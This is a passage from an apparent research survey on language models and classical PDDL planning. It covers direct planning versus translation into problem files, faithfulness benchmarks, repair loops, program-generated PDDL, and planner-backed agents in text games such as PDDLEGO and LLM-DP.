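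GPT models improved quickly. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Scrambling the names still lowered every model's score, but by much less than in 2023. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 6% fewer.

Part of that resilience could still come from memory. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised scrambled versions of Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, for example by noticing that a grid with objects to push must be Sokoban. It never recognised the other four domains. Its total fell from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others, which is a slightly smaller share. If recognition explained most of its success, its total should have fallen much more in the unrecognised domains. The model may still have learned general methods from similar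 puzzles, but it can evidently apply them to unfamiliar symbols.

The sceptics' empirical claims are therefore out of date, at least for finding any valid plan. The case for external checking has held up better, because Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no valid plan for 115 of the tasks, and its user would need a validator to know which ones. Corrêa and colleagues also say that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task requires the shortest plan, though they did not test this.

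The planners also use fewer computing resources. They run on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically finish within seconds when they succeed. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-card memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning for the scrambled tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. For an agent that has to plan repeatedly during a game, this difference could matter more than solving a few extra tasks.

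### A hundred blocks in prose

In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reach a much less favourable conclusion about direct planning. Their BlocksWorld-XXL test has 200 problems with 5 to 100 blocks, and describes each starting arrangement and goal in English. The three models, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, were smaller than those at the top of the previous comparison. Each model either wrote the plan itself or wrote a PDDL problem file for a planner, and received the domain file in both cases.

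When they planned directly, all three models scored 20% or less by 30 blocks. When they wrote PDDL instead, Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 100% up to 100 blocks, and even Qwen, which doesn't use long reasoning, stayed above 70% up to 80 blocks.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model has to produce. A formalizer lists facts, and the number of possible facts grows polynomially with the number of objects *n*, roughly as *n*^*r*, where *r* is the largest number of objects that one predicate relates. A direct planner has to find a path through the states, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of facts.

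The difference is easy to calculate in Blocksworld. With *n* blocks there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible facts of the form "block A is on block B". Each block can also be on the table, clear or in the robot's hand, which adds 3*n* facts, and the hand can be empty, which adds one more. The total is *n*² + 2*n* + 1, or (*n* + 1)². A problem file lists only the facts that are true at the start, and there are at most 2*n* + 1 of these.

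The states are the ways to arrange the blocks in stacks. Three blocks have 13 arrangements when the hand is empty: one with all three on the table, six with a stack of two, and six with a stack of three. The number then rises very quickly:

| Blocks | Possible facts | Most starting facts a file can list | Arrangements with the hand empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 7 | 13 |
| 5 | 36 | 11 | 501 |
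| 10 | 121 | 21 | 58,941,091 |
| 30 | 961 | 61 | about 2 × 10³⁵ |
| 100 | 10,201 | 201 | about 2 × 10¹⁶⁴ |

This explains why writing the file remains manageable, but it doesn't prove that writing the plan must be hard. A simple recipe solves any Blocksworld problem: put every block on the table, then build the goal stacks from the bottom up. Each block needs at most four actions, so a hundred blocks need fewer than 400, and no search is necessary. Corrêa and colleagues found Gemini 3.1 Pro using this recipe. A model that knows it can still fail by losing track of which blocks are clear, but the likelihood of that error grows with the length of the plan rather than with the number of states.

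On larger problems, the 100% score measures translation rather than planning. The planner often timed out or crashed on these problems, so Jiang and colleagues compared each generated problem file with the correct one and counted a perfect match as a successful plan, reasoning that every problem has a solution. But a correct file doesn't help an agent if the planner can't solve it in time. The score also depends on descriptions that have one line for nearly every line of PDDL, and a short description of a very large problem is harder to translate.

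### Why the two results differ

The size of the model is probably part of the explanation, since Gemini 3.1 Pro is a stronger model than Gemini 3 Flash. But Gemini 3 Flash isn't a poor planner on small problems. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, compared models working alone with the same models inside a system that writes PDDL, repairs it over up to four rounds and calls a planner. These are the success rates on PlanBench:

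| PlanBench domain | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21% | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| Logistics | 49% | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Logistics with obscured names | 7% | 100% | 98% | 97% |

Gemini 3 Flash solved nearly everything without the planner, so adding it could help very little. GPT-5.4 improved greatly with the planner. Another language model graded the answers by comparing them with reference solutions, which is less reliable than using a validator, but the 67-point gap on Mystery Blocksworld is too large for grading errors alone to explain.

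The same Gemini model scored 97% on scrambled tasks with up to five blocks and at most 20% on ordinary tasks with thirty. Problem size seems to affect its score more than familiar names do. GPT-5.4's low scores are harder to explain, because it is a later model than GPT-5, which solved some much larger scrambled tasks. The most likely cause is the settings, particularly how long each model reasoned before answering. Even a capable model can't track a long plan if it stops after a few hundred tokens of reasoning.

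The input format is a weaker explanation. Corrêa and colleagues gave their models PDDL, while Jiang and colleagues described each problem in prose. But Gemini 3 Flash turned the same prose into correct problem files, so it could clearly interpret the descriptions. Some older models even did better with prose. Given one solved example, GPT-4 solved 34% of the Blocksworld tasks in English and 12.5% in PDDL. Stein and colleagues found little difference for GPT-4o, which solved 100 of 260 tasks from English and 106 from PDDL when it wrote whole plans.

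The prompts also differed. The checklist and the two solved examples may have helped the models that Corrêa and colleagues tested, but neither study measured this. Testing Gemini 3.1 Pro on the BlocksWorld-XXL problems, with the same reasoning budget whether it writes plans or PDDL, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the model.

Small problems are more relevant to text environments than large ones. Even in an eleven-room Coin Collector house, a strong 2026 model would rarely need help finding the way if the whole house were known. Any large advantage for a planner-backed agent in these games must therefore come from something besides search, unless its language model is weak or has little time to reason.

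### Acting one step at a time in a simulator

All the direct planners above had to write a complete plan without seeing the result of any action. An agent in a text game gets a reply after each command, which might prevent the bookkeeping errors that ruin long plans.

Stein and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved many more planning tasks when it chose one action at a time and got feedback from a simulator. They tested it on 260 small tasks in 13 domains, with rules and problems in English. It solved 100 tasks by writing a whole plan at once, and 125 when it also wrote out its reasoning. With step-by-step feedback it solved 174, or 194 with written reasoning, as in ReAct. If an action was impossible, the simulator reported the unmet precondition, for instance that the truck was not at the place it was supposed to leave. A classical planner solved all 260 tasks in an average of 0.1 seconds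 each.

Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, found almost no benefit. Their program, PyPDDLEngine, lets a model apply an action, see the resulting state, list the possible actions, or return to the start. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, on 102 Blocksworld tasks from the planning competition, with 180 seconds per task:

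| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 87 (85.3%) | none |
| Claude writes whole plans | 65 (63.7%) | 44,705 |
| Claude acts step by step | 68 (66.7%) | 254,796 |

The step-by-step method solved three more tasks and used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. With a single run per task, a difference of three could easily be due to chance. The method also introduced a new kind of failure, in which the model reported that no solution existed and stopped early. This happened on six tasks, including four for which the model had found a valid plan when it wrote whole plans.

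Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from their different baselines. Stein and colleagues allowed one attempt at a whole plan. Göbel and colleagues let Claude write new plans until one passed a validator or time ran out, so their direct method was a simple form of generate-and-test. It needed a median of two attempts on the tasks it solved. A second or third complete attempt takes little computation compared with hundreds of calls that each include a growing history.

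Another explanation, from Göbel and colleagues, is that the simulator's replies contain no measure of progress. A successful action confirms only that its preconditions held. The model has to judge whether it is getting closer to the goal, and the early exits show how badly it can misjudge this. They contrast this with programming, where a failed test identifies something that needs fixing, and suggest including in each reply a heuristic estimate of the remaining distance to the goal.

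Claude's plans were surprisingly short. On one group of seven tasks that every method solved, they averaged 78 actions when Claude wrote whole plans and 79 when it acted step by step. Fast Downward's first plans averaged 197 actions, and using the remaining time to shorten them brought the average down to 93. Göbel and colleagues see Claude's short plans as a sign that the model may be recalling solutions from its training data. But a good general method for Blocksworld would also give short plans on new arrangements. The experiment didn't scramble the names or use unfamiliar domains, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

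## How well do language models turn descriptions into planning problems?

A planner solves whatever problem its input files describe, so an agent that uses one is only as reliable as the translation that produced those files. Researchers usually measure translation on fully described tasks, where the text states or implies every fact the planner needs. Poor exploration therefore can't cause a failure on these tasks.

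### LLM+P

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for much of this work. In its system, GPT-4 reads a description in English and writes a problem file, Fast Downward searches for a plan, and GPT-4 turns the plan back into English. A human expert supplies the domain file in advance, and the prompt contains one worked example, a simple description from the same domain with its correct problem file. GPT-4 therefore doesn't have to work out the rules or invent names for the predicates.

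Liu and colleagues tested the system on 20 tasks in each of seven domains from planning competitions, and compared it with GPT-4 writing plans directly after seeing an example plan. These are the success rates when a plan of any length counts:

| Domain | GPT-4 writes the plan | GPT-4 writes the problem file |
|---|---|---|
| Barman (mixing drinks) | 0% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 30% | 90% |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 0% | 0% |
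| Grippers (carrying objects between rooms) | 50% | 100% |
| Storage (moving crates with hoists) | 25% | 85% |
| Termes (building towers) | 0% | 20% |
| Tyreworld (changing tyres) | 15% | 90% |

Most of the remaining failures came from faulty problem files. In Floortile, for example, GPT-4 omitted facts about which tiles are next to each other, so the planner had no way to move the robots across the floor.

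Without the worked example, the system solved no tasks in any of the seven domains. In one Blocksworld task, GPT-4 wrote "(empty)" where the domain file has "(arm-empty)", and left out the fact that the bottom block was on the table. The prompt for that task contained the description but not the domain file, so it didn't give the predicate's name. The zero scores probably reflect this missing vocabulary as much as an inability to translate.

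The scores are now mainly of historical interest because recent models are much better at both tasks. But many newer systems still divide the work in the same way, often with the same two aids.

### Writing the rules as well

*On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (Huang and Zhang, 2024) tested whether models could write both the domain file and the problem file from English, given only the names and parameters of the actions. The test had 100 problems in each of four domains: BlocksWorld, its scrambled version Mystery BlocksWorld, Barman, and Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes carry packages between cities. A planner searched for a plan using the model's files, and a validator then checked that plan against the correct files, which the model never saw.

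For BlocksWorld and Logistics, Huang and Zhang also wrote each description in three styles. The most PDDL-like style lists every precondition and effect. For example, it says that picking up a block requires "clear block, block on table, arm-empty". The middle style uses ordinary sentences but still defines "clear" as having no other block on top. The natural style gives only general rules, for example that the robot arm can move one block at a time and only from the top of a stack. These rules imply that a block must be clear before the arm lifts it, but the models often failed to infer this and left out the "clear" predicate.

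GPT-4o's translations led to a correct plan for 89 of the 100 BlocksWorld problems in the PDDL-like style, 67 in the middle style and 60 in the natural style. The table shows how many problems out of 100 each model solved by writing a plan itself and by writing PDDL for the planner:

| Model and domain | Plan, natural style | PDDL, natural style | Plan, PDDL-like style | PDDL, PDDL-like style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
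| GPT-4o, BlocksWorld | 33 | 60 | 29 | 89 |
| o3-mini, BlocksWorld | 87 | 68 | 96 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-R1, BlocksWorld | 91 | 81 | 86 | 84 |
| GPT-4o, Logistics | 1 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| o3-mini, Logistics | 14 | 7 | 21 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Logistics | 12 | 9 | 22 | 64 |

GPT-4o, which doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers, did better with the planner in BlocksWorld whatever the style of the description. The two reasoning models did better without the planner in both domains when the description was worded naturally, but in Logistics the planner helped them a great deal when the description was in the PDDL-like style. For these models, the planner was useful mainly when the person writing the description had already done much of the formalizing. Huang and Zhang call this paradoxical, because such a description assumes that the user already thinks in terms of PDDL.

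Translation had a clear advantage over direct planning when the names were meaningless. In Mystery BlocksWorld, GPT-4o wrote no correct plans but 70 correct translations, and o3-mini wrote 74 correct plans and 95 correct translations. A translator can copy a strange name into the right place without knowing what it means. However, all the Mystery descriptions were in the PDDL-like style, so the models didn't have to supply any common sense.

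The Barman results show how much harder translation is when the model must also write the domain file. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4 received the rules and an example, and with a planner it solved all 20 Barman tasks. Here the models had to write the 12 actions and 13 predicates, and none produced more than two correct translations out of 100. DeepSeek-R1 wrote correct plans for 22 of the same problems without translating them first.

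The kind of mistake depended on the model. Llama 3.1 produced no usable PDDL in BlocksWorld, where it repeatedly wrote the keyword ":preconditions" instead of ":precondition", an error that a parser catches immediately. GPT-4o mostly made errors of meaning. Huang and Zhang examined 20 of its failures on natural BlocksWorld descriptions and found syntax errors in two and a faulty problem file in 18. On natural Logistics descriptions, all 20 failures they examined had a faulty domain file, and 19 also had a faulty problem file.

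### Three tests for a translation

On the natural Logistics descriptions, the planner found a plan for 43 of o3-mini's translations, but only seven of those plans worked in the actual task. The other 36 were valid only for the mistranslated problems. Translations therefore need three separate tests. A translation parses if the planner can read it, is solvable if a plan exists for it, and is faithful if it has the same objects, starting facts, rules and goal as the description.

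The three-room house gives a small example. Suppose the instruction is now "Fetch the coin and bring it back to the kitchen." The domain file and the starting facts stay the same, and the correct goal is:

```
(:goal (and (holding coin) (at kitchen)))
```

A model could get this translation wrong in several ways:

| Mistake in the problem file | Parses | Solvable | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closing bracket is missing | no | – | – |
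| The line `(connected kitchen pantry south)` is missing | yes | no | no |
| The goal is only `(holding coin)` | yes | yes | no |
| None | yes | yes | yes |

With the shortened goal, the planner returns the same three-step plan as before. A validator that checks the plan against the same problem file accepts it. The game also accepts all three commands, so the agent gets neither a solver error nor a simulation error. It stops in the pantry with the coin, one move short of finishing the task.

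A faithful translation can also be unsolvable if the described goal is impossible. If the house had no way into the pantry, the correct problem file would have no plan. A system that counts every unsolvable file as a bad translation would reject this correct file.

### Checking against a reference

The usual way to test faithfulness is to compare the model's file with one known to be correct. A literal comparison is too strict, because two files can list the same facts in a different order or give the objects different names. Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark by Zuo and colleagues, turns each problem into a graph of objects and facts. Its checker fills in partly specified goals before comparing the graphs, so a file doesn't fail just for leaving out implied facts. The method needs special code for each domain, which limits the domains it can cover.

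Early results on Planetarium were poor. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (Vyas, Graux and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from 2024 or earlier on 13,203 problems. For each problem, the models received a domain file and a description, but no worked example. Most outputs parsed, but the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, matched the reference in only about 32% of cases. GPT-4o-mini had the highest share of files that parsed but one of the lowest shares that matched the reference.

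More recent models have nearly closed this gap on simple domains. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave models a description and the correct domain file and let them revise their problem file up to twice. Each file had to parse, conform to the domain, and yield a plan that passed a validator. A second call to a language model, the critic, then compared the file with the description. Only afterwards did the researchers compare the final files with the references. These are the results for about 60 Planetarium problems:

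| Model | Parses | Solvable | Passes every check, including the critic | Equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 65% | 50% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with a worked example | 97% | 83% | 58% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 with a worked example | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with a worked example | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

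Each stricter test rejected a large share of GPT-4.1-mini's files, but the tests gave nearly the same results for the two stronger models. Without an example, GPT-5.5 still wrote a few files that passed every check but described the wrong problem. An agent can't detect this kind of error by running its planner.

Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions are fairly formal and close to the structure of the PDDL, so the high scores don't show that models now handle natural wording well. The scores also apply only to problem files, because every model received the correct rules.

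The gap remains very wide for PDDL 2.1, an extension of the language that can represent time and numerical quantities. Given a worked example, Claude Opus 4.7 passed every check on all 60 problems but matched the reference on only 22% of them. This comparison is stricter than Planetarium's because it allows objects to be renamed but otherwise requires the same facts, goal and quantity to optimise. Some mismatches may be reasonable alternative encodings, but others are real errors. For example, GPT-4.1-mini was given a description in which a planetary rover had to collect a soil sample while recharging as few times as possible. The model wrote the right goal but left out the instruction to minimise recharging, and the critic accepted the file.

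### Repairing a faulty file

A planner-backed agent can send the planner's error report back to the language model and ask it to correct its translation. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Logistics problem in which the model declared the package, the truck and both locations correctly but omitted the road between the locations. The file parsed, but no plan existed because the truck couldn't move. The planner's feedback pointed to the missing connection, and the model fixed the file by adding it.

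Such repairs contributed much less than training in their experiments. They fine-tuned small models on descriptions paired with correct problem files, then allowed up to five rounds of repair. The figures are the share of readable files for which the planner found a plan:

| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | 80.1% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.8% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
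| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 32.4% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 37.5% | 29.7% | 37.6% |

Repair added between 0.6 and 7.9 percentage points. It helped GPT-OSS 20B most, but only by undoing the damage from fine-tuning. The benefit was small, perhaps because error reports often don't identify which fact the model omitted. For example, the planner can report that no plan exists, but many changes to the problem would make one possible.

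Repair can also make a translation less faithful. Rosa and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini translate 60 problems from three domains in AutoPlanBench, a benchmark by Stein and colleagues. Without a worked example, 67% of its first attempts matched the reference and 40% passed every check. After repair, 57% matched the reference and 42% passed every check. The model had evidently changed some correct files in response to bad feedback.

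The critic is a likely source of that feedback. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. The critic had accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones. One rejection was based on the claim that a crate couldn't be clear while resting on another crate, although "clear" means only that nothing is on top of it. The sample is small, and the critic was GPT-4.1-mini rather than one of the stronger models, but a critic this unreliable can't replace a reference file.

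Domain files show the same contrast between form and meaning. *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models* (Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu) reports that up to three corrections raised the average share of readable domain files from 61% to 93% for the paper's own method, but the average accuracy score for preconditions reached only 64 out of 100.

Feedback from a planner works well when an error stops the planner from parsing or solving the file. It can't help with the coin that should return to the kitchen, because the planner reports no error in that file. If the described task is impossible, repeatedly asking for a solvable file may lead the model to change the task.

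### Ten thousand blocks in one sentence

Most benchmark descriptions have roughly one phrase for each fact in the problem file, but people often describe large problems much more briefly. Jiang and colleagues, who built BlocksWorld-XXL, give the example of 10,000 blocks with all the even-numbered ones in one stack. They call a problem "unraveling" when a short description stands for a very large file.

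It is easy to count what the model has to write. Suppose that the even-numbered blocks are stacked in numerical order, with block 2 at the bottom, and that the odd-numbered blocks lie separately on the table. The starting state then contains:

- 4,999 facts that place one even-numbered block on another;
- two facts for the ends of the stack, since block 2 is on the table and block 10,000 is clear;
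- 10,000 facts for the odd-numbered blocks, since each of the 5,000 is both on the table and clear;
- one fact that the robot's hand is empty.

That makes 15,002 facts, plus the names of 10,000 blocks and the goal. The model doesn't have to search, but it has to write a very long list without skipping, repeating or inventing a line.

One remedy is to translate the description sentence by sentence. The model first writes the heading of the problem file and the list of objects. A program then gives it one sentence at a time, together with the rules of the domain, and the model returns one line of PDDL. The program joins the lines at the end. On the 100-block problems in BlocksWorld-XXL, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from 30% to 100%. Without it, the model often added starting facts that weren't in the description or omitted parts of the goal.

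Translating sentence by sentence wouldn't help with the 10,000 blocks, though, because a single sentence there stands for thousands of lines. For such cases, Jiang and colleagues have the model write a program that generates the problem file, which they call higher-order formalization. A Python program for the starting facts could be this short:

```
n = 10000
facts = ["(arm-empty)", "(on-table b2)", f"(clear b{n})"]
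for i in range(4, n + 1, 2):
    facts.append(f"(on b{i} b{i-2})")
for i in range(1, n, 2):
    facts.append(f"(on-table b{i})")
    facts.append(f"(clear b{i})")
```

The program has the same structure as the description, with one loop for the even-numbered blocks and one for the odd. Its length stays the same however many blocks there are.

Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on 270 unraveling problems about stacking blocks, running lifts, delivering packages and serving sandwiches to children. The largest had 100 blocks, floors, locations or children, far smaller than the 10,000-block example. Models that wrote plans directly solved almost none of them. The strongest models kept perfect accuracy when they wrote a program to generate the PDDL, and the weaker ones did better this way than when they wrote the PDDL themselves. On the larger sandwich and lift problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used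 between 1.5 and nearly four times as many reasoning tokens to write the PDDL line by line as to write a program.

The evidence is less clear on how much the strongest models need this help. Jiang and colleagues say in their introduction that even these models lose more than half of their accuracy when they write the PDDL directly, but in their results they call the same models robust. In an extra test with 300 children, Gemini 3 Flash still wrote 80% of the problem files correctly and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 90% correctly. Neither could finish with 1,000 children. The limit for a strong model therefore seems to be in the hundreds of objects, at least in that domain.

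One wrong loop in a generating program can produce hundreds of wrong facts. In the sandwich problems, every error that the researchers examined in Qwen's programs came from the loop that assigns children to tables. Asking the model to review its loops before it finished the program raised its accuracy in all four domains. As with BlocksWorld-XXL, the scores measure only whether the file is correct, not whether a planner could solve the problem in time.

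This problem seldom arises in text games, because they describe one room at a time and mention objects individually. It is more likely to affect an agent in a warehouse, where an inventory might refer to "the first 10000 carts".

### Solving the problem before translating it

A reasoning model first writes out its working, called a trace. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, found that the models usually start solving the problem in the trace as well as translating it. In the three-room house, a model might work out how to reach the coin as well as which predicates the file needs. In principle, the trace should be about the translation only, because solving the problem is the planner's job.

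The study collected 2,000 outputs from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. The tasks were scheduling meetings, planning visits to friends, solving logic puzzles and rearranging blocks (BlocksWorld). The models wrote either ordinary Python or input for a dedicated solver. The solver was a classical planner for BlocksWorld, and for the other tasks it was Z3, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical constraints. Another language model labelled each paragraph of the traces, and its labels agreed with a person's on 103 of 110 paragraphs.

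Solver-like behaviour appeared in 85% of the traces and took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. On average, DeepSeek used about 6,100 of its 26,600 reasoning tokens per problem on this behaviour. In 77% of the traces, the solving passages contained a complete answer, but most programs did not use it and searched for a solution from scratch. The amount of solving in a trace did not affect how likely the final program was to be correct.

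The behaviour was rarest in BlocksWorld with PDDL, where it appeared in 51% of the traces and took up about 4% of the text. One reason could be that the planner does the whole search, so the model has little need to reason about it. But the PDDL prompt also supplied the correct problem file as a reference, which the Python prompt didn't. The behaviour may be more common when an agent has to write the problem file from a description.

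### Answers copied from the trace

Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163, or 9%, inherited at least part of their answer from the trace. The inheritance took three forms:

- 47 programs simply printed an answer. GPT-OSS wrote 40 of these, all in Python for the task of planning visits.
- 88 programs ran a search but had some of the decisions already fixed in the code.
- 28 programs searched in an order that would lead them to the answer in the trace.

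A solver's guarantee covers only what the solver has worked out or checked, so it doesn't cover an answer inherited from the model. If a program for the house just prints "open door to south, move south, take coin", nothing has tested whether each action's preconditions hold. The output looks the same as a planner's, but it is only as reliable as the model's own reasoning. A PDDL file can have a milder version of this fault if the model has already chosen a route. The model might leave out every room that the route doesn't use, and the planner could then find only that route or none.

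When the answer in the trace was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it, one of the 13 programs with some decisions fixed, and 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently gave a correct answer. When the answer in the trace was correct, every program that printed it passed the test, so testing outputs alone doesn't distinguish these programs from ones that actually search.

Warning the models not to solve the problem reduced the solver-like share of their reasoning by only about a quarter. Hiding the values worked far better. The model gets placeholders, such as "Person1" for a name and "T1" for a time, and the program receives the real values only when it runs. The model can still write down how the values relate, but it can't work out a schedule without the actual times.

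The average number of tokens used to solve a problem fell by 97%, from 2,820 to 78. Accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The method didn't always reduce computation, because Qwen's reasoning became 54% longer overall. In the longest of its traces, the extra text was about making the program work for values the model couldn't see.

Amonkar and colleagues tested placeholders only on the two scheduling tasks, with Python and Z3, because the values in those tasks are easy to separate from the structure. Placeholders would be harder to use in PDDL, where a problem file consists almost entirely of such values. A model can hardly write that file without seeing which door is closed and where the coin is.

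## How can a planner act in a hidden world when it is given the rules?

A planner can't find a plan from the problem file for the three-room house while the coin is out of sight. An agent can still use a planner if it sets a smaller goal (PDDLEGO), guesses where the coin is (LLM-DP), or adds an action that stands for finding it (MemPlan). All three start with a complete domain file, so the language model doesn't have to work out during the game that a closed door blocks the way.

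### PDDLEGO: a smaller goal

Zhang and colleagues give PDDLEGO a list of goals in order of preference. In Coin Collector, the first is to pick up the coin and the second is to enter a room that the agent hasn't visited. If the planner finds no plan for the first goal, the program swaps in the second and calls the planner again. In the kitchen, the second goal could be:

```
(:goal (or (at corridor) (at room1)))
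```

Here "room1" is the placeholder for whatever lies behind the door. The agent carries out the plan and reads the new description, the language model updates the problem file, and the planner tries the first goal again. A run through the house might go like this:

| What the agent reads | Change to the problem file | Goal | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, with a closed door to the south and the corridor to the east | first version of the file | enter an unvisited room | move east |
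| Corridor, no coin | put the agent in the corridor and mark it as visited | enter an unvisited room | move west, open door to south, move south |
| Pantry, with a coin | put the agent in the pantry, rename "room1", delete the closed door, add the coin | hold the coin | take coin |

The agent needs five commands. The ReAct run through the same house took six, including an attempt to walk through the closed door. Both agents try the corridor first, because a planner looking for a short plan also prefers the open passage. The subgoal sends the agent to a new room but doesn't account for which new room is likelier to contain the coin.

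The model can update the file by rewriting all of it after each observation, or by listing only the lines to add, replace or delete, in which case an ordinary program makes those changes. If the planner can't solve the resulting file, the model can retry up to five times before the agent fails the task.

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on 50 games per setting. Coin Collector had 11 rooms and a limit of 50 steps. The easy version of Cooking World had two rooms, two ingredients and 20 steps, and the hard version had five rooms, five ingredients and 50 steps. These are the shares of games won:

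| Game | GPT-3.5 Turbo chooses commands | GPT-3.5 Turbo edits PDDL | GPT-4 Turbo chooses commands | GPT-4 Turbo rewrites PDDL | GPT-4 Turbo edits PDDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Collector | 68% | 28% | 94% | 58% | 78% |
| Cooking World, easy | 0% | 68% | 4% | 94% | 98% |
| Cooking World, hard | 0% | 6% | 0% | 16% | 46% |

In Coin Collector, the simpler game, both models did better without the planner. An agent that walks into a closed door loses only one step out of fifty, but a mistake in the problem file can spoil every later plan. Failures often came from loops, where a new door led back to a room the agent had already visited. If the house had a second door between the corridor and the pantry, for example, the file might list the pantry as both "pantry" and "room2" until the model merged them. Such errors were less common when the model wrote only the changes to the file, since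 it had fewer chances to drop a connection it had recorded earlier.

In Cooking World, where one wrong step can lose the game, the planner-backed agent outperformed the language-model-only agent by a wide margin. The language-model-only agent's prompt also explained in English that a stove fries, a barbecue grills, and a wrongly prepared ingredient means failure, but nothing forced the agent to follow these rules. In the planner's domain file, only the toaster and the barbecue can make an ingredient "grilled", so any plan for a grilled potato must use one of them.

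The set-up explains part of the gap. People wrote the domain file and the subgoals for each game, and a fixed program picked up every ingredient that the agent found. The language-model-only agent had no such help, and it chose each command without first writing out its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger version of it could have done better.

Later models need the planner less for cooking. In *TALES*, GPT-4o earned 83.6% of the available points on ten Cooking World games without a planner, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned 97.3%. Those figures measure points rather than wins, and the agents had 100 steps and could restart after a fatal mistake, so they aren't directly comparable with the 4% and 0% above. Still, they suggest that much of PDDLEGO's lead came from the weakness of the baseline.

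PDDLEGO also took fewer steps when it succeeded. With GPT-4 Turbo, its successful Coin Collector runs averaged 7.8 steps, against 13.6 for the language-model-only agent. These averages include 0.2 invalid actions for PDDLEGO and 3.3 for the other agent. Without them the averages would be 7.6 and 10.3, so invalid actions account for about half of the difference. Some of the rest may be because the agents won different games, since PDDLEGO failed more often and its failures may have been in the longer ones. But PDDLEGO was about five times slower, because the model had to read and write PDDL.

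### LLM-DP: several imagined worlds

Dagan, Keller and Lascarides (2023), in *Dynamic Planning with a LLM*, have the language model fill in the missing facts. Their agent, LLM-DP, keeps a record of what it has observed and a list of possibilities for what it hasn't. It works in a loop:

1. At the start of the task, the model translates the instruction into a PDDL goal.
2. The model chooses a plausible value for each unknown fact, which gives one complete imagined world. It does this three times.
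3. A program turns each imagined world into a problem file, and a classical planner solves each file.
4. The agent follows the shortest of the resulting plans, one action at a time.
5. After each action, the agent updates its record and crosses out the possibilities that the new text contradicts. If it has learned something new, it goes back to step 2.

If none of the model's imagined worlds yields a plan, the program fills in the unknown facts at random and tries once more. A world may yield no plan because the goal is already true in it, for instance because the plate is already in the microwave.

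In tests on ALFWorld, the language model translated the goal successfully 97% of the time. One failure came from an instruction to heat a mug and put it in the coffee machine. The model called the mug a "receptacle", which is true in ordinary English. But the domain file used that word only for fixed objects such as drawers and appliances, so no plan could satisfy the goal.

LLM-DP depends on four assumptions:

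- The agent has the domain file, including every action and predicate.
- Each description of the agent's current location is complete and correct.
- Nothing changes unless the agent changes it.
- A valid action always succeeds.

The agent also needs a list of places where an object could be. ALFWorld provides this because the opening text names every drawer, shelf and appliance, though not what is inside. For the three-room house, suppose that the agent knows the coin is either in the corridor or in the room behind the door. The model might then imagine these worlds:

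| Imagined world | Location of the coin | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | behind the door | open door to south, move south, take coin |
| 2 | behind the door | open door to south, move south, take coin |
| 3 | corridor | move east, take coin |

The third plan is the shortest, so the agent moves east. It finds no coin and rules out the corridor, so the coin is behind the door in every world it imagines from then on. The run takes five commands, the same as PDDLEGO's.

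The agent went east even though two of its three guesses placed the coin to the south. If the coin is behind the door with probability 2/3, as those guesses suggest, this is a poor choice. Going east first takes two commands if the coin is in the corridor and five if it isn't, for an average of 4. Going south first takes three commands if the coin is behind the door and five if it isn't, for an average of about 3.7. The shortest-plan rule doesn't account for the extra commands needed when a guess is wrong, so the agent may search a nearby but unlikely place before a likelier one slightly further away.

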